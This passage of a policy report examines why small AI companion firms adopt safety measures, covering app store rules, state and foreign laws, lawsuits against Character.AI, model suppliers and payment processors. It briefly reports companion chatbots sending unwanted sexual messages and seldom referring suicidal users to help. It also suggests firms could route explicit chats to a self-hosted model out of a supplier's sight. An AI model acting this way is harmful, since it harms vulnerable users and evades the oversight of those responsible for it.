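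Adults complain about filters for similar reasons. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes somebody who used Character.AI to vent and found that "now even comfort is considered against the rules". The researchers found complaints about filters in nine companion communities, and posts about missing features and moving to other apps in ten. People change apps for better features as well as for fewer rules. For example, one person who praised Paradot over Replika liked that its avatar greets the user and starts a chat.

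### One companion, two versions

A firm can keep a restrained app in the store and send its customers to a more permissive website. The clearest example is Sniffies, a non-AI service for men seeking casual sex with other men. It had long run only in a browser, where it shows explicit images. In March 2025 it launched an iPhone app that was supposed to stay within Apple's content rules, but the app later left the App Store over "ongoing content restrictions". Sniffies told the magazine Out that its website "continues to offer the unfiltered Sniffies experience".

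The evidence for companion apps is less direct. SpicyChat, a role-play service, was removed from the App Store, and installed copies later stopped working on iPhones. Do and colleagues record that users then had to move to the website and complained about losing convenient access on their phones. This shows that a website can keep customers who lose access to an app, but it doesn't show that SpicyChat had made its app stricter than its site.

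For a devoted user, the move to the website may not matter much. Do and colleagues treat losing one means of access as the mildest kind of disruption, because the same character is still available on the website with its features intact. A ban on romance, by contrast, changes the character itself. They compared Reddit posts from before and after 19 disruptions of various kinds and found that signs of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these rose more when a change took away something the relationship depended on.

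Casual users are easier to lose, and app stores are good at reaching them. Someone who searches a store for "AI friend" out of curiosity may never type in a web address. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* describes research on two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites, where fewer people took part but some of the content became more extreme. A companion service that leaves the App Store might likewise end up with fewer users and more extreme content, and no store reviewer would check it.

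Several of the developers who spoke to the Bureau also built for the web, so stricter app store rules could bring them customers without affecting their own services.

### When is it worth risking removal?

A firm might weigh the extra sales from looser limits against the risk of removal from an app store. In a made-up example, an app earns $100,000 a month, 60% of it through one store. Looser limits would raise its revenue by 20%, to $120,000, but each month there would be a 5% chance that the store removes the app for six months.

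The gain is $20,000 a month. If the store removes the app, the firm loses 60% of $120,000, or $72,000, in each of six months, which makes $432,000. A 5% chance of losing $432,000 is worth $21,600, so the expected loss is slightly larger than the gain. The general formulas are:

- monthly gain = revenue × increase
- expected monthly loss = chance of removal × months removed × store share × revenue × (1 + increase)
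- break-even chance = increase ÷ (months removed × store share × (1 + increase))

Here the break-even chance is 0.2 ÷ (6 × 0.6 × 1.2), or about 4.6% a month. Looser limits pay if the chance is lower than that. The firm's revenue cancels out of the last formula, so the break-even chance is the same for a tiny firm and a large one, though the tiny firm may go bankrupt during the six months.

The example assumes that the 20% increase applies equally in the store and on the web, that all store revenue stops on removal, and that customers return as soon as the app does. It also assumes that a cautious app faces no risk of removal, and it ignores legal costs and any harm to users. The result is sensitive to most of these numbers:

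| Change to the example | Expected monthly loss at a 5% chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $21,600 | 4.6% |
| All revenue comes through the store | $36,000 | 2.8% |
| Only 30% comes through the store | $10,800 | 9.3% |
| Half the lost store sales move to the website | $10,800 | 9.3% |
| The store reinstates the app after one month | $3,600 | 27.8% |
| Removal lasts two years | $86,400 | 1.2% |
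| The firm also loses $50,000 a month from another app | $36,600 | 2.7% |
| Looser limits raise revenue by only 5% | $18,900 | 1.3% |

The gain is $20,000 in every row except the last, where it is $5,000.

Quick reinstatement changes the result most. If a firm can return within a month, removal is little more than a fine, and the store would have to remove the app more than once every four months for caution to be more profitable. Earning revenue on the web also weakens the threat of removal. A firm that earns 30% of its revenue in the store and returns after a month would break even at a 56% monthly chance of removal.

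The simple formula slightly overstates the permissive firm's losses because it counts a possible removal even in months when the app is already out of the store. With a 5% chance of removal in each month on sale, an app would last about 20 months before each six-month absence. It would therefore be removed about once every 26 months, and the average loss of about $16,600 a month would be smaller than the gain from looser limits. The break-even chance of removal rises to about 6.4% a month. The gain and loss are so close that the method of calculation can change whether looser limits appear profitable.

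Even a 4.6% monthly chance of removal is high, because the store would have to catch about 43% of such apps within a year. Whether it does depends on how well it finds violations, and nobody outside the stores knows the rate for companion apps.

Real removals vary more than the example. Apple told the developer of a random-chat app that existing users could keep using it and would still have access to its in-app purchases, according to *Apple app review removed my app*, a post on a developer forum. That firm would lose new customers but not all its store revenue at once. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* reports that new users could not find Chai in either store, but the App Store's *CHAI* listing shows that it came back. In the tests by Brigham and colleagues, Chai's character was the one that sent explicit messages, so absence from the stores does not seem to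 have made Chai cautious.

At the other extreme, Apple can expel a firm from its developer program. In *Our App Store Rejection Appeal*, a ten-person team writes that Apple terminated its whole account over problems with DreamGF AI Girlfriend. The team also lost Sunora, a music app that it says had ranked near the top in several countries. Before the termination, the team had met Apple's staff online and updated DreamGF several times to try to comply. If this account is accurate, the threat of removal got a small companion firm to change its app, though the team doesn't list the changes. It also means that a firm can try to comply and still lose its account and all its apps, which makes compliance look less worthwhile to other firms.

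The example leaves out the store's commission, which gives the firm another reason to prefer its website. If the store takes 30%, the firm keeps $50,400 of its $72,000 in store sales. Before card fees, it would earn the same on the web if it kept only 70% of those sales. However, payment companies have their own rules about explicit services.

### When caution pays

Keeping access to app stores is the best-supported commercial reason for caution. SpicyChat's users missed the app when it disappeared, and DreamGF's developer wrote to Apple to argue its case. A firm with no established website has the most to lose, because it depends on people finding its app through store searches.

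Some customers also dislike permissive companions. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews from Replika users who had received sexual messages they didn't want. One had downloaded the app to talk about their problems, and it went well until the AI suggested sending sexy pictures. Long-term users who had relied on Replika for their mental health were disappointed by what it had become. Luka therefore annoyed some customers by allowing sexual content and others by removing it. The reviews don't show which group was larger or spent more.

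Advertisers could also reward caution, since many free apps depend on them and a household brand may not want its ad next to an explicit chat. The nearest evidence comes from Disney, which was protecting its characters rather than buying ads. Disney demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, saying that the chatbots were "extraordinarily damaging Disney's reputation", as quoted in a legal filing by the Kentucky Attorney General. A small app with fewer famous characters and fewer users might escape such attention.

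The evidence that investors discourage sexual content comes mainly from OpenAI, a larger lab. OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic chat partly because investors objected, but it had plenty of other products to sell. Investors in a company with a single romantic app may want it to allow erotic chat, and a solo developer like Campo may have no investors.

Parents are harder to assess because they often neither choose the app nor pay for it. Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but their praise did not bring in subscriptions. A role-play platform with many teenage users still has a financial reason to prevent its characters from engaging in romance, because a lower age rating allows the app on more children's phones.

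A firm may be able to please most of its adult customers without being strict. The Replika reviewers objected to sexual messages they had not asked for, while the protesters of 2023 wanted a feature they had chosen and paid for. An app whose characters never start a sexual conversation, but join in when an adult asks, might keep both groups. The *AI Girlfriend* listing advertises roughly this arrangement with the words "it's up to you!"

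## What else makes small companion firms adopt safety measures?

Laws, lawsuits, model suppliers and payment companies also push small companion firms to adopt safety measures, and some require more than the app stores do. For example, New York and California require companion services to refer suicidal users to help, but Apple and Google do not. Most of these pressures grew in 2025 and 2026, while the stores were also tightening their rules, so a firm that added a safety measure in those years may have had three or four reasons to do so.

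### Companion laws in New York and California

New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When a user expresses either, the service must refer them to crisis help such as the 988 hotline. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the service must also tell users clearly that they are talking to AI, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York might never pursue a site as small as Seewa AI, the one-man site in Paris, but one day at the maximum penalty would equal about 12 years of the subscription income it had when its founder spoke to reporters.

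The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a similar law. The governor approved it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companion services to detect and respond to suicidal users. Services must also tell minors they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, firms must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, the law firm O'Melveny notes.

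The law also covers websites, which app stores can't control. The California Legislature requires firms to warn people, "on the application, the browser, or any other format" they use, that companions may not suit some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A firm that injured 200 users with one violation each could owe at least $200,000. Without the legal fees, few lawyers would take a case against a tiny company.

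On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies can be liable for failing to act. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* also provides for independent child safety audits.

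OpenAI supported the new law and already had parental alerts for ChatGPT. California is turning a larger lab's practice into a duty for small companion firms, without involving either app store. The duty will be harder for some firms to meet than others. At OpenAI, trained reviewers examine possible emergencies, while the couple who run AICHIKI read the flagged conversations themselves.

Other states have followed, and 11 had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* describes many of them as broadly similar. A small firm is unlikely to build 11 versions of its app, so it may well apply one state's rules to all its American users, or ignore the laws and hope to avoid being caught.

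### Italy, Australia and China

Italy was early to act against a companion firm. In February 2023 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, says Replika had no age checks until February 2, 2023, although its owner, Luka, said minors could not use it.

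Luka later added an age check, but the Garante found in technical assessments that it still had several faults. In May 2025 the regulator announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains its AI model. The Garante noted at the time that an appeal was pending. The case suggests that a regulator can get a firm to add a safety measure quickly but may still be trying to get a good one two years later.

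Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes require services to keep pornography, self-harm content and other harmful material away from children. The services covered include both app stores and companion chatbots, according to *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, published by the regulator, eSafety. According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026), industry drafted the codes and eSafety will enforce them where firms systematically fail to comply.

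Companion chatbots had to comply with Australia's rules by March 9, 2026. *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026) reports that shortly before that date, the country's regulator, eSafety, said it might act against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores" if chatbot firms broke the rules. This would save eSafety from pursuing dozens of obscure firms around the world. If Apple then removes a companion app from its Australian store, it may be doing so because of pressure from eSafety.

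The regulator, eSafety, had already sent legal notices to companion firms in October 2025, asking how they protected children. It says a firm that fails to answer can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* says the resulting review covered Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and that most services relied on the age users typed in. eSafety found that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators, and that some services did not check all their AI models for prompts about child sexual abuse. An app store reviewer would struggle to discover either fact by chatting with a character.

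China has gone furthest in regulating the relationship between users and AI companions. Five government agencies issued rules for human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins. Xinhua reports in *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) that the services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, set off extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

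Chinese firms began changing well before July. Xingye and other platforms were already removing or restricting characters in November 2025, but regulators did not publish their draft until December 27. If the platforms were responding to the government, they were reacting to scrutiny before they had a text to comply with, so a law can start to change behaviour well before it takes effect.

According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, China's draft rules did not cover products aimed at overseas users. If the final rules don't either, MiniMax could apply one standard to Xingye in China and a looser one to Talkie abroad.

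### When the law makes a store check ages

Several American states have passed laws that require app stores to establish users' ages and pass them on to apps. Apple and Google already offer developers tools for this, called Declared Age Range and Play Age Signals. Without such laws, each store can decide whether to provide an age signal, and each developer can mostly decide whether to use it.

Texas has the strictest of these laws now in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* explains how such laws work. Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas opens a new account and wants a companion app:

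1. The store verifies which age band she is in.
2. It asks a parent to consent to the download.
3. It sends the developer her age band and the parent's answer.

The developer can no longer claim not to know a user's age, and a minor can't get in by typing a false birth date. She could still open the companion's website in her browser, though, because the law works through the app store.

The Texas law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but it has been through three courts:

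| Date | Court | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2025 | Federal district court in Texas | Blocked the law |
| May 28, 2026 | Fifth Circuit appeals court | Let Texas enforce it during the appeal |
| July 6, 2026 | Supreme Court | Refused to block it again |

CCIA (2026), the technology trade group that challenged the law, argues that it violates the First Amendment by putting government controls on access to lawful information. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas agreed that it likely does. The Fifth Circuit's order, published on June 4, describes the law as a way to help parents supervise children's downloads. The Supreme Court disposed of the challengers' request in one sentence, without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2026). None of these rulings settles whether the law is constitutional, and CCIA expected another hearing in August.

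The other states are behind Texas. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) reports that Utah has postponed most of its law until May 6, 2027, and removed the state's power to enforce it, leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. Utah's law will cover both existing and new accounts. Alabama's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Louisiana's on July 1, 2027. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* reports that Louisiana will generally let developers rely on the store's signal instead of checking ages in other ways.

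California's law, AB 1043, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is less strict. Whoever sets up a phone enters the user's age or birth date, which nobody checks, and the system sends apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), developers must request the bracket when someone downloads their app and treat it as the main indicator of age unless they have clear evidence otherwise.

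A business that receives a signal that a user is under 18 has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range under California law, as IEEE's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill* explains. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) expects such signals to be one of the main ways of deciding when the companion law's protections for minors apply. A firm that never asked about age could once say it didn't know that a user was 14. From January, its app will have to request the user's age range from the phone, and if the range is 13 to 15, the requirement for break reminders and the ban on explicit material will apply.

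These laws make it harder to tell which changes app stores have caused. If a companion app starts treating Texan teenagers differently, the change will come through Apple's software, but Texas law will have required it. Developers' behaviour in early 2026 suggests that they were responding mainly to the legal duty. Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that many companies set their compliance work aside after the district court blocked the law.

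### Character.AI, from lawsuits to bankruptcy

Character.AI is the clearest case of a companion firm changing under legal pressure. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Two Texas families sued that December, the same month Character.AI announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In 2025 it added reports for parents on how much time their children spent in the app.

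In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling hurt every companion firm, because that defence might otherwise have ended such cases early. More families sued in September.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat. It agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, but Kentucky's attorney general sued the company that same month.

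Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported. It was once valued at more than $1 billion. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December the company said a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to continue, and the buyer will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

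There isn't much evidence that the ban on teenagers ruined the company. Few of its users had declared themselves minors, and it also had to pay for lawyers, settlements and a very large amount of computing. It is just as plausible that the company tightened its rules too late to escape the consequences of what had already happened.

Lawsuits probably frighten medium-sized firms most, because OpenAI can pay for years of litigation, and a solo developer may have nothing worth suing for and may live in another country. Character.AI was well known and had money, at least for a while, but it had no other big business to support it. Small firms that watched its troubles may have become more cautious, though others saw an opportunity to attract the teenagers it turned away.

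### Model suppliers and payment companies

A supplier can insist on a safety measure by threatening to cut off the model, which could stop the app working the same day. The best-documented example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from a small company, Latitude, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Simonite (2021), in WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reports that OpenAI found through its monitoring that players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude added a filter in April 2021. Players were furious, partly because the filter also caught innocent stories and partly because staff might read private ones.

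A model supplier is better placed than an app store to notice what users do. OpenAI could see the text passing through its own servers, while an app reviewer sees only a few test chats. But the case of Masaki Matsushita's chat app, which got nude pictures from xAI's model, suggests that a supplier may not look.

Open-weight models weaken this control. Within months of the AI Dungeon filter, a group of its players launched a rival called NovelAI, which ran on a model that anyone could download. OpenAI could not switch it off. Some open-weight licences ban certain uses, but the company that released the model can't see the conversations or take back the files. A firm like OpenCharacter, which lets users connect models they choose themselves, may not know which model produced a reply.

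A small firm can also use both kinds of model. It might rent a well-behaved model for most conversations and send the explicit ones to an open-weight model on its own machines. The supplier would see only the non-explicit conversations, and the user would notice at most a change of style.

Payment companies matter mainly on the web, since Apple and Google usually handle payment inside their stores. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of people who appear in or upload content, and review the content before publishing it. These rules suit photographs and videos better than text conversations with a fictional character, but they could apply to a companion that looks like a real woman.

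Card processors can put strong pressure on firms, as they did on Civitai, a website where people share AI image models. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it over explicit content, and that month it banned models made to depict real people, the technology site 404 Media reported. Civitai was also under legal pressure, so the processor may not have been the only cause of the ban. The case is relevant to companion firms that keep explicit content out of their app but offer it on a website. Apple has no control over the website, but a card processor can put pressure on the firm by refusing to handle its payments, unless customers are willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

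### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| If the cause is | The change should appear |
|---|---|
| A new Apple rule | In the iPhone app, but not on Android or the website |
| California's companion law | For Californian users, in every version |
| Texas's app store law | For Texan users of the iPhone and Android apps, but not on the website |
| A model supplier | In every app that rents the same model, at about the same time |
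| A payment company | On the website's paid features first |
| A lawsuit | In every version of the sued firm's product |

The simplest calculation compares one firm's versions before and after a rule changes. In a made-up example, Apple tightens its rule on explicit chat, and researchers measure how often the same character refuses explicit requests:

| Version | Refusals before | Refusals after | Rise |
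|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Android app | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Website | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The website's rise can't come directly from Apple's rule, and may reflect a better model. Subtracting it from the iPhone app's rise leaves 25 points:

- store effect = change in the iPhone app − change on the website

The formula can understate or overstate the effect of Apple's rule. A two-person firm may run a single filter for all three versions because that is less work. Refusals would then rise to 75% on all of them, and the formula would give a store effect of zero, even if Apple's rule caused the whole change. A firm might instead loosen its website to keep customers who were annoyed by the iPhone version. If the website's refusals fell from 40% to 20%, the formula would give a store effect of 55 points, although many users would have moved to the less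 safe website.

Comparing places can help separate the effects of laws from those of app store rules. Texas and Utah are a useful pair until May 2027 because both have the same Apple and Google rules, but only Texas's law is in force. Researchers could set up new accounts for a 14-year-old in each state and compare how the same app behaves. The court rulings also help, because Texas's law was blocked for the first five months of 2026 and then revived. If a feature appeared in Texas in June but not in Utah, it would be hard to attribute to Apple's rules.

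The date a firm adopted a safety measure is, on its own, the weakest evidence of why it did so, because firms act early when they expect a law and late when they doubt anyone will enforce it. But dates can rule out some causes. For example, an Apple rule can't explain a change that a firm made a month before anyone outside Apple had seen the rule.

### Three safety measures

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors came in the middle of a very crowded six weeks:

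| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 13 | California's governor signs the companion law |
| October 16 | eSafety sends Character.AI a legal notice |
| October 29 | Character.AI announces the ban |
| November 5 | New York's law takes effect |
| November 13 | Apple adds its rule on age limits for creator content |
| November 25 | Character.AI starts cutting off minors' chats |

Apple's rule is an unlikely cause of Character.AI's ban because it came two weeks after the company's announcement. The rule also required much less, only that apps restrict minors' access to content above the app's own rating. Neither state's law required a ban. Character.AI's policy also covered its website as well as its apps, whereas a response to Apple alone might have covered only the iPhone app.

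The remaining pressures are lawsuits and wider attention from regulators. Character.AI told eSafety that its improvements included the restriction on open-ended chat, age assurance and software that analyses the mood of conversations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*. But a firm will naturally tell each regulator about every improvement it has made, so the list doesn't show that eSafety prompted the changes. With wrongful-death cases already in court, Character.AI would probably have done something about minors even if Australia had never written to it.

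Replika's age check is easier to explain. The app had none before February 2, 2023, and the Garante cited risks to children in its order that month. The order came from one regulator and applied to one country, and no new store rule is known to have required the same thing. Luka's removal of erotic role-play, within about a day of the order, is harder to explain. The timing suggests that the Italian order was the cause, but users far beyond Italy complained. Researchers comparing Italian and American users would have found no difference and might have dismissed the regulator's role.

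Crisis referrals, the third measure, can show whether the laws themselves have an effect, because neither store requires them. If companion apps began offering helplines in November 2025, New York's law would be the obvious explanation. But when Liao and colleagues tested Replika and Character.AI after both states' laws had taken effect, the apps seldom referred suicidal users to crisis help.

The laws may have achieved little so far. Another possibility is that the firms offer referrals only to people who seem to be in the United States, which the researchers could have missed because most of them work in Singapore. Repeating the conversations from New York and Singapore on the same day would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out. If the referral rate were low in both places, the result might interest New York's attorney general.

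### What Apple's tracking rule changed

There is good evidence from privacy rules that an app store can change what small developers do, but the effect depends on how the store enforces the rule. Apple's privacy labels, introduced in December 2020, show on an app's listing what data the developer says the app collects. App Tracking Transparency, introduced in April 2021, requires an app to ask the user's permission before it can read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies follow one person across many apps. If the user refuses, iOS withholds the code.

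*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store, one from before Apple's changes and one updated to comply with them. The researchers examined the apps' code and recorded what data the apps sent. As Apple had promised, the permission rule stopped apps from collecting the identifier without consent. The operating system controlled access, so the rule worked whether or not the developer was conscientious.

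The labels did much worse. About a fifth of the apps were labelled as collecting no data, and roughly 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, a ready-made piece of code from an advertising or analytics company. Having the code doesn't prove that an app uses it, but most of these apps also contacted a known tracking company when they first started. The labels were especially unreliable for less popular apps, which is a reason to doubt that small companion firms will rate themselves accurately.

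Some of the errors were probably unintentional. Li, Reiman and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022) and found that they misunderstood Apple's terms and did not always know what data other companies' code collected. Companion app developers who use another company's language model have a similar problem, because the model can write things they never expected.

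Even the rule that iOS enforced had limits. The average number of tracking libraries hardly changed, and many apps still collected enough details about the phone to help identify it. Kollnig and colleagues found a few apps using a server to work out a substitute identifier, which broke Apple's rules. iOS could block access to an identifier stored on the phone, but it couldn't monitor what a company did with other information on the company's servers.

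Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* that the number of apps kept growing after Apple announced its tracking rule. Developers used fewer advertising tools and more tools for payments and logins. This weakens the argument that a strict rule would drive most small firms to the web, although a companion firm whose whole appeal is explicit chat has more to lose than a game company that shows ads.

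Apple's 18+ rule for romantic companions works like a privacy label because both depend on the developer's answers. Google's Restrict Minor Access is closer to the tracking permission because the store itself keeps minors out, but Google hasn't required it for AI companions. A phone could likewise block an adult companion app for a user whose verified age is 14. But the phone couldn't make the character send a suicidal user to a helpline, because the reply comes from the developer's server.
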